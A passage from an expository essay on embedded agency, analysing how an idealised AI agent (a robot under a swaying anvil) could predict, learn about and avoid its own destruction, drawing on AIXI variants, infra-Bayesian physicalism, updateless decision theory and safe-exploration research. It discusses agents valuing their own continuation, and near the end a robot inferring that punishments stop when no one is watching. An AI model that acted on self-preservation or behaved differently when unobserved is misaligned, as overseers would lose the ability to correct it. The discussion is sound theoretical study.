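2^(−L) ÷ 2^(−(L + 3)) = 2³ = 8

The odds are 8 to 1 in favour of Zeros on the first day, and they are the same after a year, when the robot has received more than 31 million pictures. If these were the only two hypotheses, the robot would give Silence a probability of 1/9, or about 11%. The crash can't raise that probability, because it can refute Silence but never Zeros.

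Most bad bridge hypotheses don't survive as long as Zeros. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* described an agent that believes it is a rock, using a bizarre code that translates the states of the rock's atoms into its experiences. Such a code can be made to fit all the agent's past experiences, but it will fail on the next few, so an agent that learns soon has to give it up. Zeros is hardly more sensible after noon, when it maps a heap of scrap to pictures, but by then the robot can no longer receive the picture that would show the mistake.

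### Which program is shorter?

Three bits is a small difference, since one typed character usually takes eight, and an eight-bit difference would make the odds 256 to 1. Bensinger expects the program that stops to be the longer one, but a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* argued the reverse. The commenter's reason was that a program that predicts experiences after AIXI has smashed itself must make an exception for the matter that does AIXI's computing, while a program that applies the same laws to all matter doesn't need one.

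Another reader replied that every candidate program has to treat that lump as special, because it has to pick out whose inputs to print. The commenter answered that AIXI can learn from evidence that its inputs come from a particular machine, but that it is false to treat the machine as special in the sense that its destruction wouldn't matter. The distinction is fair, but a false prediction can still take fewer bits to encode than a true one, and nobody in the exchange counted the bits.

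The count depends on the programming language. Suppose a program models the workshop as a list of named entries, and the falling anvil deletes the entry called "camera". In Python, looking up a missing dictionary entry stops the program with an error unless the programmer has written in a default, so the simplest program stops when the anvil lands and needs extra code to print zeros instead. In AWK, an older language for processing text, a missing entry counts as zero in a calculation, so the simplest program prints zeros unless code is added to stop it.

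Solomonoff and the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov showed independently in the 1960s that the choice of language changes the length of the shortest program for a given output by at most a constant. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter is put in front of it, so the shortest program can't grow by more than the interpreter's length. In ordinary prediction, enough data will outweigh any constant. But no data will distinguish Zeros from Silence, so the constant's effect remains. A change of six bits turns odds of 8 to 1 for Zeros into 8 to 1 for Silence, and real interpreters are much longer than six bits.

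Whether the robot moves also affects which bridges are available. A bridge that reads a fixed place works only if the robot stays at its bench. Once the robot rolls across the workshop, that bridge reads empty air and mispredicts the next picture. The programs that survive have to follow the camera. They could track the matter that makes it up, which would lead them to the scrap after the crash, or look for something that works as a camera, in which case they would find nothing. So a moving robot can rule out the total bridge that reads a fixed place, but not the one that tracks the camera's matter.

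### Gaps that end

The robot has never lost power. Suppose somebody switches it off at ten in the evening and on again at six in the morning, without moving it. The memory chip holds no charge in between, so Zeros predicts eight hours of black pictures, 28,800 of them. The robot receives none. One picture shows the workshop clock at ten, and the next shows it at six.

The six o'clock picture rules out Zeros, which gave it a probability of zero. Silence is consistent with the picture because it prints nothing until the computer is working again. A night without power can therefore give the robot evidence for a partial bridge, although a crash can't.

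Zeros could remain viable if patched to print nothing while the robot is switched off but zeros once it is crushed. The patched program needs the same test for a working computer that made Silence three bits longer, plus a second test to distinguish a crushed robot from one that is only switched off. If the second test takes five bits, the weights relative to the original Zeros are as follows.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight before the night | Weight after it |
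|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | L | 1 | 0 |
| Silence | L + 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Patched Zeros | L + 8 | 1/256 | 1/256 |

Among these three, the probability of Silence rises from 11% to 97%, because the night has ruled out the simplest total bridge and the total bridge that replaces it is more complex than the partial one. The odds of Silence against the patched program were 32 to 1 before the night and will stay there, because no picture can distinguish those two either.

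One could also put the gap in the physics, as with Cai's northern tile, and suppose that the workshop jumped straight from ten at night to six in the morning. This hypothesis takes more bits than one in which the eight hours pass, because the jump would have to leave the tea cold, the dust settled and the battery a little lower, exactly as eight hours would have done.

Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia give people weaker evidence than the missing black pictures give the robot, because people can have experiences they don't remember. A patient who wakes from a general anaesthetic usually remembers nothing of the operation, which is what we would expect if there had been no experience, or if there had been one that left no memory. The robot has the same difficulty if somebody could have wiped the night's pictures before six. Zeros combined with a wiped memory fits the record as well as Silence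 does, though the wipe has to be described too. The missing black pictures are good evidence only if the agent can trust its record, and an embedded agent keeps its record in chips that other people can access.

Lesser damage gives evidence too. A commenter told Bensinger that humans start with an intuitive dualism and revise it after enough evidence. Even people who claim to believe in souls understand that drugs, injuries and illnesses that affect the brain can change how someone thinks. This favours bridge hypotheses on which percepts depend on the state of the hardware, but it doesn't quite settle whether the crushed robot's experience ends. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger mentions people who believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind while complete brain damage frees it to go somewhere better. A bridge hypothesis of that kind fits every injury that anyone has lived to describe.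 Only the prior counts against it, because it seems more complicated than a hypothesis on which experience fades with the brain and then stops.

The analogy is weakest on how long a gap lasts. The robot finds out about a gap from the picture that follows it, so every gap in its record has ended. If it had spent a thousand nights switched off and extended that pattern, it would expect another picture after the anvil too. Those nights are evidence that some physical states come with no percept, but not that such a state can last forever.

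That has to come from the physical part of the hypothesis. A switched-off robot wakes because somebody turns it on, and nobody reassembles flattened chips. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* sketched an agent that would reason this way. Whenever its voltage fails, time skips forward for it until the voltage returns. It would predict that if something destroyed it, nobody would find and reconnect the remains, so the skip would last until the universe ended, which the commenter put a few million years off. The robot under the anvil can reason similarly without any special concept of death. Its nights without power support a bridge hypothesis that assigns ∅ to a computer that isn't running, and it can watch whether the scrap on the next bench ever starts up again.

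## Do theories that place the agent inside its world model settle the matter?

The robot needs a bridge hypothesis because its model of the workshop is separate from its stream of pictures. Several theories are meant to close this gap by including the agent's own reasoning in what it models. They all represent destruction in some way, but its probability often depends on something the theory doesn't specify.

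### Bits that the world can overwrite

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the separation between a Cartesian agent and its environment in two steps. First they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent proposes the code it will run next, but the environment determines the code it actually gets. At this stage an infinitely powerful machine outside the world still runs the agent's code. They then removed that machine, so that the environment computes the agent by the same laws as everything else.

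Write π_t for the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t, and π_<t for its contents at all earlier times. The value of continuing from there is

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

where the sum runs over everything π_t could be. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each way the world might develop, u scores the contents so far between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight placed on time t. The formula has no separate actions or percepts. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

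Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and u is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose one program sits still and its heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step, while another dodges gliders and its heart has a 99% chance. Over ten equally weighted steps, the first keeps its heart for 5.9 steps on average and the second for 9.5.

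Destruction here means that the string of bits doesn't contain the heart. The cells always contain something, so the formula doesn't need missing probability or a symbol for "no percept". The chance of destruction at the next step is the total probability that ρ assigns to strings without the heart.

This is a clear answer to the designer's question, but not to the agent's. Orseau and Ring point out that u and γ need not appear in the winning program, and that the only genuine choice is the one the programmers make before it starts. A program could win by avoiding every glider without estimating its own danger. The designer also needs ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they have little insight into it, since it describes the universe we live in.

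They also leave open what it means for an agent to live or die. After the first step, π_t is only a readout of whichever part of the world u selects. That part can move with the heart across the grid, or it can be the whole grid. If somebody melted down the robot and built an identical one from the metal, the designer's choice of u would determine whether the robot had been destroyed. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

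Treating the agent as an ordinary part of the world can also affect how it reasons about its future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) describes a follow-up by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They found, in a model based on formal logic, that an agent that sees its future selves as ordinary parts of the world can put off an important task forever. A robot with this fault could delay leaving the bench day after day until the anvil fell.

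### Worlds that contain another reasoner

Reflective AIXI keeps the usual percepts and actions but widens the class of hypotheses. Ordinary AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so it can't consider a world that contains an AIXI. Reflective AIXI avoids this problem by using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. As defined in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), the oracle lets a program ask whether another program's probability of printing a 1 is above some number p, even if that other program also uses the oracle.

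A program could seem to create a paradox by asking the oracle which digit the program is more likely to print, 1 or 0, and then printing the opposite of the oracle's answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random with equal odds, so the program prints each digit half the time. An agent that plans with the oracle's help is also a program with access to the oracle, so it can appear in its own hypotheses.

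So the robot can model its twin on the next bench as a reasoner like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a Solomonoff prior over whole universes, agents included, never treats an agent and its surroundings as independent, because a universe whose parts share code takes fewer bits to describe. If each robot's program takes 1,000 bits and an instruction to copy it takes 10, a universe with two identical robots takes 990 fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated robots. The prior therefore favors the universe with identical robots, and the twin's actions are evidence about what the robot will do.

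But the oracle must also answer questions about programs that never print anything more. The earlier hypothesis gives 0.6 to a swaying anvil and 0.3 to a still one, with 0.1 missing. If a program asks whether the probability of swaying is above p, the oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.6 and no for any p above 0.7. It may switch from yes to no anywhere in between, and the switching point becomes the completed probability of swaying. If that point is 0.64, the anvil sways with probability 0.64 and hangs still with probability 0.36, which leaves no probability missing. Leike and colleagues describe this as assigning the missing probability arbitrarily. A robot that completes its hypotheses this way can no longer treat the missing 0.1 as the chance of getting no picture.

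A programmer could restore the ending by adding hypotheses that eventually print Martin and colleagues' death-percept, D, forever. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that completion doesn't change a program's probabilities if the program is certain to print something, so it wouldn't change these hypotheses. But, as with Zeros and Silence, the weight of each would depend on how many bits it takes to write "and then D forever".

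Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they think it is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one of the oracles that reflective AIXI relies on. The program's answers eventually settle near the right ones, but nobody can tell when they have settled.

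### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, so its hypotheses predict the robot's next move as well as its next picture. The history can then end before a picture or before a move, but only an ending before a picture affects the robot's plans. To compare tugging the rope with rolling aside, joint AIXI works out which pictures would follow if the robot had already made each move. This excludes any chance that the anvil lands while the robot is still deciding.

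Joint AIXI also has trouble learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct sequence of percepts falls to zero, whereas the probability under ordinary AIXI's mixture never drops below a fixed positive value. The proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which Kusum explains. They use the predictor's forecasts to choose each digit that the environment will copy, so that the predictor is far from certain about the copy infinitely often.

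The result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter stress that a working joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. They don't know whether the agent would behave well in reasonable environments.

They also show that normalising the mixture lets it learn the copying rule, whatever the actions. If the normalised forecast approaches certainty, the probability of the wrong digit must approach zero, so almost all of the unnormalised mixture's missing confidence is semimeasure loss. Suppose that at some late step the mixture gives 0.8 to the correct digit and 0.001 to the wrong one. The loss is then 0.199, and normalisation raises the 0.8 to 0.999. If that loss is a chance of death, joint AIXI puts its risk of dying at about one in five, in an environment that only copies digits. Under an adversary, such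 false alarms would keep recurring. Normalisation removes them only by setting the estimated risk of death to zero in every case.

Kusum shows that Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle learns the copying rule without this trouble. The proof builds a hypothesis that follows the rule for each percept and uses the predictor's own forecasts for each action. With the oracle, this hypothesis is itself one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's total disadvantage against it can't exceed a limit set by the length of the rule. The argument works for rules that give probabilities or certainties, and for any choice of actions. If the rule and a fixed constant come to 40 bits, the predictor should miss by more than 0.1 at most 1,386 times.

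That guarantee is excellent for a predictor with unlimited time to learn. However, it limits how many bad forecasts the predictor makes but not when it makes them, and a single bad forecast could destroy the robot under the anvil.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines the two ideas in self-reflective AIXI, an agent that uses the oracle and predicts its own actions. Predicting its own actions would help a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI plans its actions without predicting them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, planning to behave properly each time. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that its actions go wrong there.

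The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island but might stay ashore because it isn't sure it would choose to keep swimming once in the water. Wyeth offered a proof that an agent with enough self-trust acts almost optimally, but later marked the theorem as broken. Similarly, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to settle on the best response, even with the true universe among its hypotheses. In any case, radiation damage is closer to lost memory than to destruction, and because of the oracle, the robot again has no missing probability that could represent an end of percepts.

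### Destruction as a program that no longer runs

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, starts with programs instead of percepts. In this theory, an agent exists wherever the world runs the agent's program. The theory is meant to determine, in stages, which programs the world runs, given a physical description of it.

1. List the possible computational worlds. Each one specifies an output for every program. The robot can't run every program, so it is unsure which of these worlds is the real one. In some of them, its own program responds to a swaying anvil with "roll", and in others with "stay".
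2. List the possible physical states, such as where the robot and the anvil are.
3. Form hypotheses about both together, for example that if the program's output is "roll", the robot ends up by the wall. Where the robot has no basis for a single probability distribution, a hypothesis contains a whole set of them.
4. Apply the bridge transform. Roughly, this checks whether a program's output could have been different while the physical state stayed the same. If it couldn't, the physical state carries information about the output, and the world is running the program.
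5. Choose the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the hypotheses allow. The loss depends on which programs the world runs and on what they output.

Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of being by the wall if its program outputs "roll" and a 20% chance if it outputs "stay", because somebody sometimes moves it. Otherwise it will be at the bench. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 at the wall and 0.1 at the bench, for a total of 0.3. Within that overlap, the robot's position could be the same whatever the program outputs, so the probability that the world isn't running the program is at most 0.3. A crushed robot is the same heap of scrap whatever its program outputs, so the overlap is complete and the limit rises to 1.

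So destruction means that the agent's program no longer makes any difference to the world. For Zeros to be true, the world would have to go on running the robot's program on black pictures forever. Scrap doesn't run programs under ordinary physics, so Zeros would need a contrived extra law, which would take about as many bits to specify as the robot's program. That could be millions of bits, far more than the three-bit advantage Zeros had over Silence. This is the best reason any of these theories gives for expecting experience to end, although Kosoy and Appel left open exactly which prior to put on physical hypotheses.

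The bridge transform, however, can establish that a program is running but never that one isn't, because a closer look at the scrap might always reveal a fine detail that depends on the program. The probability that the crushed robot's program has stopped can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. The robot needs a definite number to plan with, and it gets one only if there are limits on what it may care about.

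### The monotonicity principle

Under this restriction, called the monotonicity principle, running more programs must never increase the loss if the outputs of all programs stay the same. An agent that obeys it faces its worst case when the world runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows. It therefore plans with the upper limits, 0.3 for the working robot and 1 for the crushed one.

An agent with other preferences can't avoid the principle by writing them into its loss function. Suppose the robot assigns a loss of 10 to running in pain and 5 to not running at all. Under the theory, if the robot is crushed, its program might still be running in pain somewhere in the scrap. The worst-case loss is then 10, so the robot acts as if being crushed were at least as bad as the pain.

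For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must therefore be the worst outcome. Adding a copy of the agent can never increase the loss, because the loss depends only on the copy that is best off. If the agent can experience only a red room or a green one, experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing either, and nothing can be worse than experiencing neither, even if the red room is a torture chamber.

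Many people disagree. They can imagine a life so bad that not existing would be better, and they think adding a tormented person to the world makes it worse. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge the conflict and suggest several explanations. One is that an agent has never died before, so it can never be certain what follows, and an apparent preference for death may really be a hope for something better afterwards. That may fit some people, but it is wrong about anyone who expects nothing after death and prefers that.

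A simple repair would be to keep only the cases in which the world runs as few programs as possible. The robot could then conclude that the scrap isn't running its program. But a more detailed description of the same scrap might show that it is, so learning more physics could overturn the conclusion instead of refining it. Marcus Ogren's 2025 non-monotonic version of the theory tries to remove the monotonicity principle, so that an agent can count the running of some programs as a harm. Any version that does this needs a way to treat a program as not running, which the original bridge transform can't provide.

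### Deciding without updating

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, needs no bridge from percepts to beliefs because the agent never updates its beliefs on its percepts. Before its first percept, the agent uses its prior probabilities to score complete policies, each of which specifies an action for every history it might have. It then follows the policy with the best score.

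In the loose-bolt example, the anvil sways on a loose bolt in 12 cases out of 100 and on a tight one in 8. Suppose that the anvil falls in exactly those 12 cases, that being crushed is a loss of 10, and that rolling aside is a loss of 1. Always staying gives a total loss of 12 × 10 = 120 over the hundred cases, while rolling whenever the anvil sways gives 20 × 1 = 20. The robot adopts the second policy without calculating that a swaying anvil means a 60% chance of a loose bolt. Being crushed counts as a bad outcome in some of the worlds the robot considered at the start, whether or not anyone receives a percept of it.

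But the robot must still know which events in those worlds depend on its program, which is close to what the bridge transform is meant to determine. It also needs probabilities for its own program's output, which are hard to get. Wyeth notes that the best current proposals estimate such probabilities better than any reasonably fast method but take exponential time, and suspects that a satisfactory version would have to go through much of computational complexity theory.

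An updateless agent also does without a current probability of destruction that improves with evidence. Evidence can change what the agent does, as the swaying anvil does here, but only in ways that looked best from the start. The agent also doesn't favour the history it is living through over others it could have had.

Suppose the workshop's owner tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the owner shows it to the robot and hangs up an anvil that is certain to fall. If it lands heads, the owner hangs up nothing, works out whether the robot would have stayed put after seeing tails, and gives it a benefit worth 30 if it would have. A policy of staying is worth half of 30 minus half of 10, which is 10. A policy of rolling aside is worth minus one half. The coin lands tails, and the robot stays put even though it can see both the coin and the anvil.

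## How can an agent learn what would destroy it without being destroyed?

The robot can't work out from any of these theories how far a bolt can loosen before it gives way. It has to learn such facts about its own workshop, but most of learning theory concerns agents that learn by trying things. If the robot tugs the rope to see what happens, it may bring down the anvil and be destroyed before it learns anything.

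### Traps

A trap is a set of states that an agent can enter but never leave. An environment is ergodic if it has no traps, so the right actions can take the agent from any state to any other. A workshop is ergodic if an engineer repairs all damage overnight, but not if the engineer scraps flattened robots.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two buttons. One gives a high reward forever, the other gives a low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 at each step. An agent that presses the left button averages 1 if that button is the good one and 0 if it isn't. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin can expect an average of one half in either case, and no rule guarantees a higher expected average.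 Experience can't improve the choice, because the first press fixes all later rewards.

Theorists usually measure learning by regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with some better policy. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This is reasonable if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A thousand mistakes that each lose 1 unit of reward, spread over a million steps, add 0.001 to the average regret per step. But a robot that brings the anvil down at step 1,000 loses the rewards from the remaining 999,000 steps.

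Most of the guarantees that Plaut and colleagues survey therefore assume that the agent can recover from any error. Some theorists periodically return the agent to a starting state. Others compare it only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard a crushed robot performs perfectly, since no policy could earn it more reward. A smaller group allows for catastrophes but tells the agent beforehand which actions are safe.

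A commenter on *Bridge Collapse* told Bensinger that the first papers on AIXI also mention the problem and then assume ergodicity. The commenter doubted that the problem has a general solution, because an agent needs either a prior suited to its environment or somebody to supervise it.

### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, without ergodicity, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current situation. This standard doesn't penalize the agent for traps it has already fallen into.

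The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the robot tugs the rope seven times and never again.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real workshop until the eighth tug, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. Nothing in the robot's history rules this environment out. If the robot were in it, a fortune would always be one tug away, and the robot would never collect it. So the robot is not asymptotically optimal.
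4. The same argument works for any number of tugs, and for any computable plan in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often.
5. If each tug has at least a 1% chance of bringing down the anvil, the robot has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tugs and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. The limit is zero.

The robot survives only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself, for instance because somebody takes the rope away. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated once it has no recurring opportunity to destroy itself. They grant that the word would not suit a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it had no such opportunity, since a person can destroy themselves with even a pen. The word still seems too strong for a robot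 whose engineer has made the workshop safer.

The proof doesn't depend on what destruction is. It also applies to painting the workshop green, which the robot will either do or lose the opportunity to do. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined, but suggest it could mean a reward of zero forever, or percepts that no longer depend on the agent's actions. Histories in their model never end, so the theorem covers a robot that receives black pictures forever, but not one that stops receiving pictures. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the best available reward only on average.

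The theorem is a strong argument against wanting an agent to be optimal in every computable environment, because in some of them, paradise comes only after the agent tugs on something an eighth time. One of the three researchers who proved it wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

AIXI does not have to try everything, because it weighs each possibility by its probability. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, which we can picture as levers. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but has a 50% chance of never giving a reward. With their choice of prior and discounting, trying the uncertain lever once at the start has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing,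 another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up. AIXI might give up on the rope in the same way, but it might also tug the rope once while it still knows very little, and one tug could be enough to destroy the agent.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore for it. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, this probability falls to zero. They prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its planning horizon doesn't keep growing.

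In experiments, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. However, only its exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own judgement, it can still walk into a trap it has misjudged.

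In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. This is far stricter than averaging those chances, because even tiny risks add up over many steps.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help at a rate that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy comes from a family simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting without danger, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can both fall to zero.

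Both results assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a there. The assumption is that for some number L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Suppose situations differ only in how many millimetres the bolt has worked loose, and L is 0.02. If the mentor has shown the robot what to do at 3 mm, doing the same at 3.5 mm changes its chance of survival by at most 0.01. At 13 mm the difference could be as large as 0.2, so the robot should ask the mentor again.

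Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the method to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. They prove that the agent can come to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. This is useful for a robot with a good mentor, but the mentor must have found out which bolts are dangerous without dying, most likely by seeing what happened to somebody else.

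### Forty robots out of fifty

Suppose the robot has watched anvils fall on 50 similar robots, and 40 of them stopped working. It wants to know its own chance of destruction if its anvil falls. It doesn't know the underlying rate, and before watching, it considered every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Cohen and colleagues use this kind of prior for an agent that is learning how often an action pays. Applied to anvils, it gives

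chance of destruction = (40 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) = 41/52, or about 79%

The extra 1 and 2 come from the prior, which counts as much as having seen two more robots, one destroyed and one spared. If the robot started with a stronger prior, equivalent to having seen 99 robots survive and one destroyed, the same 50 cases would raise its estimate to only 41/150, or 27%. After 400 losses in 500 cases, its estimate would be 401/600, or 67%. The robot can therefore correct a poor prior by learning of other robots' destruction, which it can't do through its own.

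The calculation treats the robot as the fifty-first member of the group. In other words, nothing that distinguishes it from the other 50 makes it more or less likely to survive. Let q be its probability that this is true, and suppose it would otherwise put its chance of destruction at 1%. Its overall estimate is

q × 79% + (1 − q) × 1%

| Probability of being like the others (q) | Chance of destruction |
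|---|---|
| 100% | 79% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 1% |

Watching another 50 robots would make the 79% more precise, but it wouldn't change q, because the others would fare the same whether or not this robot was an exception. To raise q, the robot has to examine itself. It could compare its parts list with theirs, or check whether a weak magnet slows its arm as much as it slows theirs.

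Similarity also comes in degrees. Suppose that 12 of the 50 robots had a steel plate over the computer, and only 3 of those stopped working, while 37 of the 38 without a plate did. The same formula gives a robot with a plate a 29% chance of destruction and a robot without one a 95% chance, so 79% would be badly wrong for either.

All these numbers are about robots that stopped working, but the robot wants to know whether its pictures would stop. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger describes how an agent that counts itself as part of the world can connect the two. It learns from its own case which physical states go with which experiences, applies this to other minds, and then uses what happens to them to predict its own experiences. If the robot's pictures have always depended on a certain circuit, it can infer that its neighbour's pictures stopped when the anvil flattened the neighbour's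 matching circuit. AIXI can't reason this way, for the same reason that it couldn't learn from its twin.

### Harmless tampering

AIXI might learn something about its own hardware from damage it survives. Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant of AIXI for this purpose. Wyeth now calls it hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the robot's computer, and the robot moves its arm right when it would have chosen left. Ordinary AIXI's formula doesn't specify what to do after an action AIXI would never have chosen. The obvious extension accepts the recorded action and plans as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. You learn nothing about the game's rules from the friend's bad moves, and AIXI would likewise learn nothing about its computer from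 the magnet.

The hardened version ignores its record of past actions and keeps only its percepts. At each step it does the following.

1. It works out what it would have done at the start.
2. It takes the first percept it actually received and works out what it would have done next.
3. It continues in this way through all its percepts up to the present.
4. It treats these recalculated choices as its real actions, and plans from there.

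If the agent calculates that it chose left but the camera shows the arm moving right, something in the world must have changed the movement, so the magnet's effect is now a fact about the game.

Let μ be the world and f a rule, possibly random, for how tampering changes the agent's actions. Let μ_f be a world identical to μ except that the tampering is one of its own laws. Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI, with its actions tampered with in μ, receives every sequence of percepts with exactly the same probability as ordinary AIXI left alone in μ_f, so its expected reward is also the same.

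Suppose the magnet sits on a red shelf and reverses a quarter of the robot's movements near it. Hardened AIXI faces the same problem as a player whose controller works only three times in four there, and it can learn to stay away. If the tampering always swapped left and right, the agent could learn to choose left in order to move right. If a program can compute the rule f, then μ_f is an ordinary hypothesis for AIXI.

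The theorem concerns tampering, so the anvil requires a further step. Wyeth imagines that engineers first show the agent plenty of the outside world and tamper with its computer in harmless ways. The tampering follows the laws of physics, so a short program can use the same laws to predict both the workshop and the altered movements, and such programs gain weight. Applying these laws to a falling anvil suggests that the agent's choices will never again have their intended effect, and perhaps that its reward will be zero forever. The agent would then avoid the anvil without believing that its choices depend on a computer.

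Wyeth has proved the equivalence between the two worlds, but it is still a conjecture that the programs with the right physics would gain enough weight and would generalize from magnets to anvils. Wyeth offers the argument only for a very good approximation of AIXI, and hasn't been able to prove how cruder ones would behave. The conjecture is plausible, because a rule that worse damage causes worse interference is simpler than one that makes an exception for total destruction. But Bensinger's critic in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests one such exception. AIXI might expect to move objects more easily once its clumsy body was out of the way, and no amount of harmless tampering would refute that.

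Even if the step works, the robot would expect to lose control but not to stop receiving pictures. That expectation is enough to make it roll aside if losing control means losing reward. Wyeth also suspects that this agent could learn about its place in the world only from interference with its actions, not from seeing that other computers exist. If so, seeing 40 flattened robots would still not lead it to see itself as another robot like them.

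### Pain and upbringing

Hutter has always insisted to Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. He argues that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Wyeth was not convinced at first, but came to think that some variants of AIXI could avoid destroying themselves with a little early guidance from engineers. Engineers could also fit the agent's robot body with sensors that lower its reward when something presses on the casing. The agent would then start avoiding such pressure long before it understood the danger.

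Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time the child leaves home, it should know enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of parenting too.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger's critic doubts that rewards and punishments can teach an agent what would destroy it. Some dangers kill without warning. Programmers can punish a robot for going near any cliff, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal. The robot would also learn only what its programmers consider deadly. If it expected them to overlook some exotic danger, it would expect no punishment and have no reason to take care.

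The size of the punishment also matters. Suppose the robot loses 50 points whenever it approaches the edge, but assigns a 1% probability to finding a reward of 10,000 points at the bottom. The expected reward from jumping is 100 points, which exceeds the 50-point loss, so a good Bayesian robot would jump. To prevent this, the programmers might need a punishment about as large as all the reward the robot could ever earn, and avoiding it might then dominate everything the robot does.

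Finally, the robot may notice that a hand always moves towards a button just before a punishment. It would reasonably suspect that the cliff is harmless when nobody is there to press the button, and it would be right that the punishments stop then.

This last objection is strong against a programmer with a button but weak against a sensor in the casing, which measures pressure directly and works whether or not anyone is watching. But the sensor does not deter a robot that expects a fortune at the bottom of the cliff, and it gives no useful warning of an anvil, which can rest on its bolt for years and then crush the robot in an instant.

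One commenter replied to Wyeth that people are a poor example of managing without such a signal, because they have one. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and many of them injure themselves badly. A boy in one affected family performed street theatre in which he put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died just before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a house roof. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a report on a brother and sister with a related condition, attributes many such patients' wounds to curiosity.

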